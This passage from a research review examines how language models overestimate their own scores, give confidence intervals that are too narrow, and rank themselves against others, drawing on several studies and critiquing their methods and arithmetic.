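| Mixtral 8x7B | 35.0% | 89.4% | 36.1% | 70.6% |

Every model overestimated its score under both methods. Gemma, for example, predicted about nine right answers out of ten and got fewer than four. Asking separately reduced the overestimate by 7 to 27 points and left accuracy almost unchanged.

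In Xu and colleagues' results for the three main models, average calibration error across the nine combinations of subject and level fell from 24.7 points to 14.5 for Llama 3 70B, from 38.7 to 13.8 for Claude and from 17.9 to 13.2 for GPT-4o. These averages are calculated from the nine published results. The paper's own column of averages swaps Claude's and GPT-4o's figures, so it lists a 63.8% reduction for GPT-4o instead of about 26%.

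Asking separately may simply lower a model's estimates without improving its self-knowledge. That would reduce error on hard questions, where the estimates are too high, and increase it on easy ones. The results partly fit this explanation. On college biology, where the models got about 90% right, the error rose from 5.0 to 17.1 for Llama and from 7.9 to 17.1 for Claude. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can cause underconfidence on easy tasks. However, GPT-4o's estimates also followed its accuracy more closely under the new method, and its error on college biology fell slightly.

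On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with no answer options, GPT-4o overestimated its accuracy when it answered in the same reply as its estimate and underestimated it when it gave the estimate separately. Its average confidence was 78% in the first case and 25% in the second, but it got 36% right in both. The test used only 100 questions. The paper also reports a calibration error of 6 points for the separate estimate, which must be wrong if the averages are right, because calibration error can't be smaller than the 11-point gap between average confidence and accuracy.

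Xu and colleagues suspect that producing answers dominates the model's reasoning, so it gives a default confidence figure, but they say the mechanism is unclear. Their experiment measures overestimation but not overprecision, because they did not ask how sure a model was of its predicted score.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) studies whether AI agents can judge and control how long they work. In some of its preliminary tests, agents predicted their scores on ProgramBench, where an agent receives a finished program and its documentation and has to write its own version from scratch. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their final scores by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, but Claude Opus 5 mostly underestimated its own.

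In the main experiments, agents running Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also mostly overestimated how long tasks would take them. People usually underestimate this, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. A model can therefore overestimate the quality of its work while underestimating its speed.

### Predicting success before a task

An agent deciding whether to take on a job has to judge its chances of success in advance. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, before they tried. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model's average prediction was higher than its success rate. The overestimate shrank steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but there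 was no such trend in the Llama or GPT families. Most models did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

For this test, the researchers turned off hidden reasoning in the models that allowed it. Otherwise a model could have solved the task privately before giving an estimate that was supposed to come first. Xu and colleagues' method has the same problem with reasoning models, which can answer all ten questions before predicting their score.

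A second experiment tested whether experience helps models predict their own success. A model received nine work contracts in a row, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline. Success earned a dollar and failure cost a dollar. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one. The model saw the results of its earlier attempts. At the ninth contract, all the models still predicted success more than half the time.

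Some models learned to be cautious anyway. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. It got no better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones, so the gain came from accepting fewer contracts. GPT-4.1 barely changed and made almost nothing. Moore and Healy's students also failed to improve with feedback, but that is easier to explain, because they could infer little from one quiz about the difficulty of the next. Here the success rate was the same throughout.

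Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, allowing for some risk aversion. This seems to conflict with *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, in which models kept answering as the penalty for error rose. Both results can hold because Barkan and colleagues did not vary the stakes of their contracts. A model may use its estimate to decide which tasks to attempt and still not become more cautious when the penalty for failure rises.

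In the third experiment, models worked on 499 longer, multi-step software tasks and estimated their probability of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models with hidden reasoning were no better than those without it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also reports systematic overconfidence in all the coding agents it covers.

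Estimates may therefore get worse after a model has answered. Barkan and colleagues note that Xu and colleagues and Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues both found many models more overconfident after answering than before. The latter study, *Quantifying uncert-AInty* (2025), compared people and chatbots on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures, and asked both for their confidence before and after. According to Barkan and colleagues, the chatbots' predictions were usually about as accurate as people's or better. This comparison is more favourable to the models than Sun and colleagues', although the tasks and measures differ.

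Showing a model its past results helps it predict its own accuracy, but less than it should. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) covers 26 open models that work with images. Without a record of past results, their predictions of their own accuracy were wrong by 22.0 points on average. Seeing 15 marked questions for each skill tested reduced the error to 12.3. Seeing the same questions and their answers without marks reduced it only to 18.8, so the models learned little from looking over their own answers. If they had simply repeated the accuracy shown in the marked record, the error would have been 8.7. A formula that also moved each model's figure towards the average of the other models, more strongly when the record was short, had an error of 5.8.

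### What repeating human experiments on models can show

These experiments borrow their designs from psychology, and parts of those designs don't work for models. Psychologists can usually assume that participants haven't seen the questions, but a model may have read both the questions and the answers during training. It would then look capable and well calibrated for reasons that wouldn't carry over to a new problem. LifeEval shows how common this can be. Among these studies, Sun and colleagues' generated questions protect against it best. A model asked to predict its score on a well-known test could also repeat the published scores of earlier models. Models may also have read about the hard-easy effect itself.

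Repeated samples from one model also don't vary the way a group of people does. Moore and Healy's 82 students differed in knowledge, expectations and temperament, so their average is evidence about students in general. Michael and colleagues set output randomness to zero for every model except o3, and when Sun and colleagues reran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o five times, fewer than 2% of the answers changed each time. With 10,000 questions, the standard error of GPT-4o's gap is about half a point, but that precision applies only to GPT-4o with that prompt. For a claim about language models in general, the sample is five models from two companies. Having one model play many characters doesn't solve this, because Xu and colleagues found that changing the persona shifts stated confidence but leaves accuracy about the same.

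Wording is the most serious problem, because it can change the answer more than switching models does. On expert physics, Claude 3 Sonnet's calibration error was 65.0 points when it predicted its score alongside its answers and 16.7 when it predicted separately. When Xu and colleagues asked for a confidence figure with each answer, the error was 55.6, and when they asked for several guesses with a probability for each, it was 19.5. They write that their results depend heavily on precise prompting. People are sensitive to wording too, as the weak agreement between four measures of certainty in the earlier section showed. But researchers can't simply assume that a model has a settled private estimate behind all four figures, so a statement such as "Claude 3 Sonnet overestimates itself by 50 points" means little without the question that produced it.

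These experiments can show how a particular model behaves under a particular prompt, but they are weaker evidence about causes. Moore and Healy could test their explanation because they asked students for a forecast before showing them the quiz, and could then measure how far later estimates moved from it. Xu and colleagues showed the models all ten questions before asking for a prediction, so their data can't separate a model's prior expectations from its reading of the questions.

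### Whether models show the hard-easy effect

The main part of the pattern also appears in language models. Michael and colleagues found it across tests and within LifeEval, where only the difficulty changed, and Xu and colleagues found overconfidence on hard subjects and some underconfidence on easy ones. This is probably because confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, the explanation Erev, Wallsten and Budescu gave for people.

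Most models' estimates respond even less to difficulty than people's do. In Moore and Healy's experiment, students' average scores fell by 8.2 points out of ten between the easy and hard quizzes, and their estimates fell by 7.1. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points between high-school and expert physics, but its predicted score fell by only 3. The comparison is rough because the ranges of difficulty differ and guessing on multiple-choice questions keeps a model's score from falling as low as the students' did. But a weaker response to difficulty makes the hard-easy effect larger, so these models overestimate their scores on hard questions by much more than the students did, who overestimated theirs by 0.8 points out of ten.

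Models underestimate themselves on easy tests less reliably than they overestimate themselves on hard ones. The students' estimates matched their scores on quizzes where they got about 59% right, and they underestimated themselves on easier ones. In Michael and colleagues' tests, the models were still overconfident at 82% correct and became underconfident only on tests where they got about 95% right. This may be because models start from a much higher expectation than the students, who expected to get about half the questions right. A model that assumed it would get 90% right and adjusted too little for difficulty would overestimate itself on all but the easiest tests. No one in these studies measured that starting point, and GPT-4o's underestimate on SimpleQA shows that a different prompt can change it.

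The hard-easy effect is weakest in reasoning models on LifeEval, and it may be fading or reversing elsewhere. The effect would predict overestimation on ProgramBench, which includes many tasks that leading agents can't yet complete. Claude Opus 4.8 did overestimate by about 20 points there, but its successor, Opus 5, mostly underestimated.

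## Overprecision: confidence intervals that are too narrow

Researchers test a model for overprecision by asking it many questions with known numerical answers, such as the length of the Danube. For each question, they ask for a range that the model is 90% sure contains the true figure. They then compare the percentage of ranges that do contain it with 90%.

Many studies that report overconfidence don't use ranges. In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT tests for 18 human biases and called it "highly overconfident". In their main experiment, they gave puzzles to the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then asked each how confident it was in its answer, from 0% to 100%. This measures confidence in individual answers, which doesn't isolate overprecision.

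### From a hit rate to a width

A hit rate gives a rough estimate of how much too narrow a model's ranges are, if the true answers follow a normal curve around the middle of the ranges. A range that reaches z standard deviations to each side of its middle holds the truth with probability 2Φ(z) − 1, where Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. A range has to reach 2.58 standard deviations each way to hit 99% of the time. If it hits only 65% of the time, it reaches only 0.93, so it has 0.93 / 2.58, or about 36%, of the width it needs. By the same calculation, the ranges given by Moore and Healy's students, which hit 73.1% of the time at 90.5% confidence, were about two thirds as wide as they should have been.

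However, a range can also miss because its middle is in the wrong place. Suppose a model's ranges are exactly wide enough to hit 90% of the time when centred properly, but they all sit one standard deviation too low. They will hit about 74% of the time, the same as well-centred ranges with 68% of the needed width, so the hit rate alone can't distinguish the two cases. The model is too sure in both, because its ranges should allow for the chance that the middle is wrong. But the remedies differ. If the middle stayed misplaced, the ranges would have to be about 40% wider to reach 90%, whereas a better estimate of the middle would fix the problem without widening them.

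A model could also get a perfect hit rate by giving extremely wide ranges. Most studies therefore add the Winkler interval score, which is the width of the range plus a penalty when it misses. The penalty is the distance from the range to the true answer, multiplied by 2/α, where α is the intended chance of a miss. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so missing by one unit adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. For a 99% range, it adds as much as 200. Lower scores are better, and a model gets the best score on average by giving ranges that match its own probability estimates.

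### Hit rates that don't rise with the requested confidence

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki et al., 2025) introduces FermiEval, a test built from Science Olympiad questions that ask for an order of magnitude, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). It uses 500 questions for testing and another 500 for tuning corrections. The model gives its range as two whole-number powers of ten. Rounding to whole powers should make well-calibrated ranges contain the true answer slightly more often than the requested confidence level, so it can't explain a low hit rate.

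The main models were small and inexpensive: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, which the paper calls Grok 3 mini in one place and Grok 4 Fast in another. On average, their 99% ranges held the answer about 65% of the time. Requesting a higher confidence level barely helped. GPT-4o mini's ranges held the answer 63% of the time at a requested level of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Assuming a normal curve, the ranges were 55%, 42% and 36% as wide as they needed to be. That share fell because the needed width grew while the ranges stayed roughly the same width.

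The missed answers were also far outside the ranges. GPT-4o mini's average Winkler score for 99% ranges was 238, and each power of ten by which an answer falls outside the range adds 200 points. Even if its ranges had been ten powers of ten wide on average, the missed answers would have been more than three powers of ten outside them on average. A few extreme cases may account for much of this, since the answers run from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰. But errors of that size suggest that the model often centered its ranges in the wrong place. They also mean that the errors have fatter tails than a normal curve, so the ranges were probably less than 36% as wide as they needed to be.

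### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation called the perception tunnel. They assume that a model forms a sound probability distribution over possible answers, but uses only a slice of it for each reply and treats that slice as the whole distribution. The slice holds a fixed share β of the total probability and starts at a random point I, so it covers cumulative probabilities from I to I + β.

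When asked for a range at confidence level c, the model leaves out (1 − c)/2 of the slice at each end. If F(x) is the probability, in the full spread, that the answer is below x, the lower bound L and upper bound U satisfy

F(L) = I + β(1 − c)/2

F(U) = I + β(1 + c)/2

The hit rate is the probability between the two bounds. Subtracting the first line from the second removes I and leaves

F(U) − F(L) = βc.

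The hit rate should therefore equal the requested confidence (c) multiplied by the share of the probability distribution that the model uses (β). If that share is 65%, 99% ranges will contain the true value about 64% of the time. The paper's appendix gives the hit rate as c/β, which must be a mistake, because it would be 152% here.

The formula can be checked against GPT-4o mini's three hit rates.

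| Requested confidence | Observed hit rate | Share β this implies | Prediction if β is 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 0.70 | 59% |
| 95% | 59% | 0.62 | 62% |
| 99% | 64% | 0.65 | 64% |

The tunnel hypothesis fits the data fairly well, although it predicts a rise of about six points and the observed rates show no trend. With 500 questions, each rate has a standard error of about two points, so errors of three or four points are not decisive. But the data fit slightly better with a simpler assumption, that the model gives much the same range whatever confidence the prompt asks for. Its hit rate would then be about 62% at every level. The two explanations differ more at low confidence levels. For a prompt that asked for 50%, the tunnel hypothesis predicts a hit rate of about 33%, while a model that ignored the request would still hit about 62% of the time. FermiEval's lowest level was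 90%, so it did not test this.

The hypothesis also predicts that repeated ranges for the same question will differ, because the slice moves. Epstein and colleagues prove that, if the hypothesis holds, combining many replies recovers the full spread. For a 90% range, one would take the 5th percentile of all the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of all the upper bounds. They report no experiment with this method.

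One experiment suggests that GPT-4o mini's stated ranges leave out uncertainty that the model represents elsewhere. The researchers had the model answer with a single whole number and read the token probabilities of the candidates. They then built a range by adding candidates, starting with the most likely, until the total probability passed the requested confidence. These ranges contained the correct answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time at the three confidence levels, far more often than the stated ranges did. However, their Winkler score at the 90% level was worse, at 33.3 against 27.9 for the stated ranges, probably because the extra hits didn't make up for the extra width.

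### Overprecision or a failure to follow the instruction

Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, asked for ranges at confidence levels as low as 60%. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on questions with numerical answers: 1,606 from MMLU (a collection of exam questions on many subjects), 2,058 from medical exams, and 3,262 from FinQA (which covers companies' financial reports). The prompt explained what the bounds meant and told the model to widen the range the less sure it was. The table gives the hit rates when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

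| Model and questions | 60% requested | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, MMLU | 68.9% | 68.0% | 68.1% | 68.2% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 60.4% | 59.8% | 60.6% | 60.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, FinQA | 17.0% | 16.1% | 18.3% | 19.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU | 60.0% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, medical | 49.4% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 47.7% | 48.3% |
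| GPT-3.5 Turbo, FinQA | 7.4% | 6.8% | 6.5% | 5.5% | 6.2% |

Bahaj and colleagues also report that the length of a range had almost no correlation with the requested confidence. The flat hit rates are better evidence that the requested confidence had little effect on the ranges, because the answers ran from single digits to trillions, and the correlation could be near zero across that spread even if every range widened.

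These results count against the perception tunnel, at least as a general account. Under that hypothesis, a hit rate can't exceed the requested confidence, because β can't exceed 1, but GPT-4o mini hit 68.9% of the time on MMLU when the prompt asked for 60%. However, the tunnel assumes a continuous spread of possible answers, and a model that knows an answer will hit at any requested level. Perhaps GPT-4o mini knew about two thirds of the MMLU answers and had little idea about the rest. That would also make hit rates flat, although a sound judge asked for 95% would still have given much wider ranges on the questions it didn't know.

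Whether a flat hit rate shows overprecision depends on whether the confidence level attached to the ranges is the model's claim or the researchers'. On MMLU, GPT-4o mini gave much the same ranges at 60% and 95% confidence. They were about right for 68%, so they were too wide at 60% and too narrow at 95%. If the model ignored the number in the prompt, the apparent overprecision at 95% reflects the researchers' choice of number as much as the model's beliefs. Bahaj and colleagues lean towards this view. They found that the ranges, relative to the size of the answers, were shortest on MMLU and longest on FinQA, where the models knew least. The models therefore adjusted their ranges to the difficulty of the questions but not to the requested confidence level.

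That doesn't rule out overprecision. On FinQA, GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the correct answer at most 21.1% of the time, far below even the lowest confidence level requested, so they were too narrow on any reading. GPT-3.5 Turbo's medical ranges were too narrow by the same test. The FinQA results may exaggerate the problem, because the published prompt has no separate place for the financial report that each question concerns, so the model may not have seen it. But a model without the report should have given extremely wide ranges. The cause also matters little to someone using the ranges, since ranges labelled 95% that contain the correct answer 67% of the time are misleading either way.

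One way to separate the explanations is to give the model a fixed range and ask how likely the true answer is to fall within it, as LifeEval did. The models' confidence rose as the range widened, but not enough.

### Newer models on forecasts

More recent models do respond to the requested confidence, but too little. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026) tested eleven models on 1,000 numerical forecasts, such as the size of the 2025 silver supply deficit. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' documented knowledge cutoffs. In the main version, the models could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025 before giving a 90% range. The last column below shows the result of applying the normal-curve calculation to their hit rates.

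| Model | Hit rate of 90% ranges | Share of needed width |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 0.76 |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 0.60 |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 0.53 |

The best models were about as overprecise as Moore and Healy's students, although forecasting world events is a very different task from predicting a quiz score. In the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families, newer models generally did better than older ones.

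When Qin and Andriushchenko removed the 90% figure from the prompt, GPT-5.4's hit rate fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%, so including the figure had made the models widen their ranges. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.1, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave wider ranges when asked for 95% confidence than for 80%, but their hit rates fell further short of the requested level as that level rose. The shortfall in these models can't be mainly due to ignoring the instruction, which makes it better evidence of overprecision than GPT-4o mini's flat hit rates.

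All the models gave wider ranges, relative to the size of the answer, when their estimates were less accurate, but their hit rates still fell further below the confidence level on harder questions. Averaged over the models, the hit rate was about 86% on questions where the model searched once and 65% where it searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko think the extra searches are a sign of difficulty, not a cause of worse forecasts. Most models also did worse on large answers, with hit rates above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10 and below 65% when it was above 100,000.

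Ranges centered on wrong estimates probably explain part of the shortfall here as well. Qin and Andriushchenko infer from Sonnet 4.5's high interval score that its ranges were wide and still missed. But that score, calculated on logarithms of the values, also rises when a range misses by a long way. GPT-5.4 scored 7.3. If width alone had produced that score, its upper bounds would typically have been more than a thousand times its lower bounds, so most of the score must come from penalties for misses. A rough calculation suggests that the missed answers were typically a factor of three or four beyond the nearer bound. Misses that large suggest mistaken estimates as well as narrow ranges.

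### Model size and extra reasoning

The lowest hit rates for recent models come from *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, April 2026), which tested eleven models on 400 questions about population statistics, covering personality traits by country, American and international health data, and the labour market. The models' 95% ranges held the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. If the errors are normally distributed, these ranges were only 6% to 30% as wide as they needed to be.

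Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with only 9.5% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The gap was narrower between GPT-5.2 (20.0%) and a smaller GPT-5 model (14.8%). The larger models also made more accurate estimates. Opus 4.5's median error was about 23% of the true value, and Haiku's was about 90%. The larger models' intervals may therefore have contained the true value more often as much because their estimates were more accurate as because they judged uncertainty better.

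Hobor and colleagues ran nine of the models at different levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. More effort produced wider ranges, but the hit rate didn't change significantly. Comparing effort levels is difficult because some models left more questions unanswered at low effort, and the ones they did answer were easier. In an extreme case, DeepSeek's reasoning model left 88.8% of the questions unanswered at low effort because it used up its allowance first.

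On *QuantSightBench*, by contrast, reasoning helped some models. With background information but no searching, Opus 4.5's hit rate rose from 65.4% at low effort to 72.6% at high effort. Sonnet 4.5 gained about three points and Gemini 3 Pro two, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Step-by-step reasoning also raised GPT-4o mini's average hit rate on Bahaj and colleagues' MMLU questions from 68.0% to 80.5%, but didn't help GPT-3.5 Turbo. These results probably differ because reasoning helps when a model can work out the answer from the information it has, but can't supply a health statistic the model doesn't know. Hobor and colleagues give much the same explanation.

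The same models did much worse in Hobor and colleagues' test than on *QuantSightBench*, even though the test asked for ranges with a higher confidence level. The wording may be one reason. A published example asks what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness and requests "a 95% confidence interval". In a survey, that phrase usually means the margin for sampling error, which is about four points either way for 500 respondents and a true figure of 40%. A model that interpreted the request this way would give a narrow range that left out its own uncertainty about the figure. Opus 4.5 was off by more than 23% of the true value on half the questions. That is about nine points when the true figure is 40%, so a range of four points either way would miss it more than half the time. Hobor and colleagues don't test this explanation.

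The models' central estimates on the health questions were also clearly off. For percentages from the American health survey, their median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. They did well on rare conditions and badly on common ones, so widening their ranges would have hidden the error without correcting it.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) also tested models on population statistics, but asked for a full probability distribution instead of a range. Models chose a type of distribution and its parameters for each of 178 figures, such as the average funding of non-tech companies outside the United States with more than ten employees. The researchers picked the conditions at random so that few of the figures would appear in training data. The models' estimates were about as informative as five records drawn from the data. Larger models and reasoning models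 were usually better calibrated, but confidence was only weakly related to accuracy in every model. The study's score rewards both an accurate center and an appropriate spread, so the results don't isolate overprecision either.

### Correcting the ranges

Researchers can correct low hit rates without changing the model by using a statistical method called conformal prediction. Epstein and colleagues used a version that starts with the model's ranges for n questions with known answers. Each range is scored by the distance from the true answer to the nearest end of the range, counted as positive if the answer is outside and negative if it is inside. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the requested confidence. For 99% ranges and 500 questions, this is the 496th score. They then extend every new range by that amount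 at both ends.

On average, the corrected ranges contain the true value at least as often as requested, whatever the distribution of the model's errors. In FermiEval, the correction brought all three main models close to the requested hit rates. The average Winkler score across those models fell by 25% at the 90% level and by 59% at the 99% level.

Hobor and colleagues multiplied the width of each range by a factor instead of adding a fixed amount, because the answers ran from fractions to thousands. This brought hit rates close to 95% in most cases. They report that ranges had to grow by two to five times, but their formula extends the new range on each side of the estimate by that multiple of the original range's full width, so the new ranges are about four to ten times as wide as the old ones. The normal-curve calculation gives a similar result, between about three and seventeen times.

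The guarantee holds only if the new questions are like the ones used for the correction, as if both sets had been drawn at random from the same pool. The correction must also use at least 9 questions for 90% ranges, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 for each model and subject, but 15 is too few for the 95% ranges they wanted, because the rule would call for the 16th of 15 scores.

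Even with enough questions, the guarantee holds only on average. The corrected ranges may be too wide on easy questions and too narrow on hard ones, and the method doesn't change the estimates at their centre. It is most useful for a model that does the same kind of task repeatedly, such as forecasting monthly sales. It helps little with a rare event like a particular war, because there are few comparable cases with known results to calibrate against.

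## Overplacement: whether models rank themselves above others

Researchers have much less evidence on overplacement in language models than on overestimation or overprecision. Several studies show that models favour their own answers, their own name or their maker. Overplacement requires believing that one's lead over others is larger than it is, so this favouritism isn't overplacement.

### What a test needs

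A test of overplacement needs four numbers, all for the same task and on the same scale: the model's estimate of its own result, its estimate of a rival's result, and both actual results. The researcher should ask for the two estimates separately, because people misplace themselves more when asked for a direct comparison. The tasks should range from easy to hard, since people overplace themselves mainly on easy ones.

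The test must also specify whom the model is comparing itself with, which could be a person, another model or a copy of itself. People differ so much that "a person" needs a definition, such as a randomly chosen participant who answers the same questions. Sun and colleagues met part of the requirements for such a test by having participants and models answer questions from the same pool. Asking the models how many questions a participant would get right would have met most of the others.

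If the rival is another model, the researcher can easily run it on the same questions. But a model may have no information about a rival released after its training data ends, so the researcher has to decide whether to describe the rival or only name it. The simplest case is a comparison between two copies of the same model. They have the same expected score, so any average lead in the model's estimates is overplacement.

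A full test of overplacement would ask a model to predict its own score and another named model's score on the same questions, then give both models the questions. The closest studies each omit part of this design. It is unclear whether anyone ran the full test in 2026.

### Rational people who rank themselves above the median

The older test, which counts how many people rank themselves above the group's median, has a more basic problem. *Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011) shows that most members of a group can rank themselves above the median without anyone reasoning badly.

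Their example is a large population of drivers, of whom a third are poor, a third are middling and a third are good. In any one period, poor drivers have about a 59% chance of causing an accident, middling drivers 56% and good drivers 5%, which averages 40%. At first, drivers know these figures but not their own type. After one period, 60% of them have caused no accident. By Bayes's rule, the chance that an accident-free driver is a good one is

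(1/3 × 0.95) / 0.60 ≈ 0.53.

Each accident-free driver therefore has a better than even chance of being in the best third, and should expect to cause accidents at a rate of about 30% instead of 40%. If asked, 60% of the population would say they drove better than average, and the evidence each of them had would justify that belief.

This happens because good news is more common than bad news in the example, and bad news is more informative. A driver who has caused an accident has only about a 4% chance of being a good one. Averaged over all drivers, the probability of being good is 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.4 × 0.04, or about one third, which is the true share of good drivers. The drivers' beliefs are accurate as a group, although counting those who rank themselves above average makes the group look overconfident.

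A researcher can avoid the objection by asking for probabilities and averaging them. If more than two thirds of drivers each put more than 50% on being in the best third, the average would exceed one third, and some of them would have to be wrong. Burks and colleagues' restrictions on rational judgments work in a similar way. Moore and Healy's design avoids the problem because it doesn't count rankings. Any design in which the true lead is zero by construction, such as a comparison between copies, also avoids it.

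In *Among these 8 models, what's your rank of intelligence?*, an informal poll, the AI vendor Opper asked eight models to rank themselves within the group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast each claimed first place, Claude Opus 4.6 claimed second and Perplexity's Sonar Pro claimed third. GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.5, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5 all claimed fourth. The ranks from one to eight add up to 36, but the claimed ranks add up to 23, so the models placed themselves a total of 13 places too high.

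The total doesn't show which models were wrong. The two models that ranked themselves first account for seven of the 13 places, but one of them could be correct. The four that ranked themselves fourth account for only two places, because the average rank among eight models is 4.5. Sonar Pro's answer cited an intelligence index that gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 the same top score, and by that measure GPT-5.4 underplaced itself. Several models also wrote that they didn't know which rivals were in the group. Each model gave only one rank, and the ranks that rational judges think most likely for themselves don't have to average 4.5, for the same reason that 60% of the drivers can rationally put themselves in the best third.

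### Estimates for an expert and a layman

Xu and colleagues came closest to copying Moore and Healy's comparison. They asked each model to predict its own score on ten science questions and the score of a character called A, who was an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. To get A's actual score, they had the model answer the questions as A.

The paper calculates overplacement as the error in the model's estimate of the other person's score minus the error in its estimate of its own. Moore and Healy subtract in the other order, so the signs are reversed. When the paper reports "overplacement" towards experts, the model inflated the expert's score more than its own, which Moore and Healy would call underplacement. By their definition, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B all underplaced themselves against the expert and overplaced themselves against the layman. GPT-4o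 and Llama also overplaced themselves against the random person, while Claude's estimates were about right.

The actual score for A is the model's own score when it plays a role, so these results don't show how the models compare themselves with real experts or laymen. The models' accuracy hardly changed from role to role, so their actual lead over A was always close to zero. The measure therefore mostly reflects the gap between the two estimates.

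Suppose a model predicts a score of 7 for itself and 9 for an expert, then scores 5 both as itself and in the expert's role. It predicted that it would be two points behind, but the recorded gap is zero, so by this measure it has underplaced itself by two. But if real experts would score 8, the model is three points behind them and has overplaced itself by one. The reverse could happen with a layman. A model that predicts a low score for a layman on graduate-level physics is probably right, but the experiment counts this as an error because the model used its own knowledge to answer as the layman.

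The experiment does show that models predict different scores for experts and laymen, and that their predictions for themselves fall somewhere between. Even this result depends on the wording of the prompts. The published prompt for the estimate describes A in the third person, while the prompt for the answers tells the model that it is the expert or layman, so the estimate and the score it is checked against refer to different things. To test overplacement, the researchers would have to give the questions to real experts and laymen.

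### The same answer from the model and from a user

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared a model's confidence in identical answers, so they didn't need a rival's score. A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns labelled as coming from the user or the assistant, which is the model itself. The researchers took four-option exam questions from MMLU, inserted each option in turn as either the assistant's reply or part of the user's message, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Since the answer is the same in both places, any average difference in confidence is an error.

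They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a choice among seven labels from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more confident each model was when the answer was presented as its own.

| Model | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Labels |
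|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

Every gap is positive, but a model's gap varies too much between methods to be summarized by one number. For example, Qwen3 30B has the smallest gap in the table's first column and the largest in the other two. Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. The six open models showed the same pattern on arithmetic word problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without answer options, with average gaps of 7.5 to 19.6 points.

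This fits the definition of overplacement, because the models judged that there was a difference when there was none, but it concerns one answer and not general ability. The models are also hardly comparing themselves with someone else, since the prompt presents the answer as part of the question without indicating that the user believes it. Part of the gap may also come from wording and not from the position of the answer, since one prompt uses the phrase "your answer" and the other "the answer".

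The extra confidence might also be a sensible response to misleading evidence. With the chat format, the six open models got between 58% and 83% of the MMLU questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so if a model had chosen an answer, that would be good evidence for it. But the researchers often inserted answers the model had not chosen, and the model could not tell this from the transcript. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues interpret the result similarly, as the model trusting that it would not have given an answer without good reason. A model that made this inference would resemble Moore and Healy's quiz taker, who reasons well from a signal that happens to be wrong.

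The result is still surprising, because chat models tend to agree with their users, which would have raised confidence in the user's answers. It also suggests that the confidence Michael and colleagues measured in their HaluEval test was too high, because they presented ready-made answers as the models' own.

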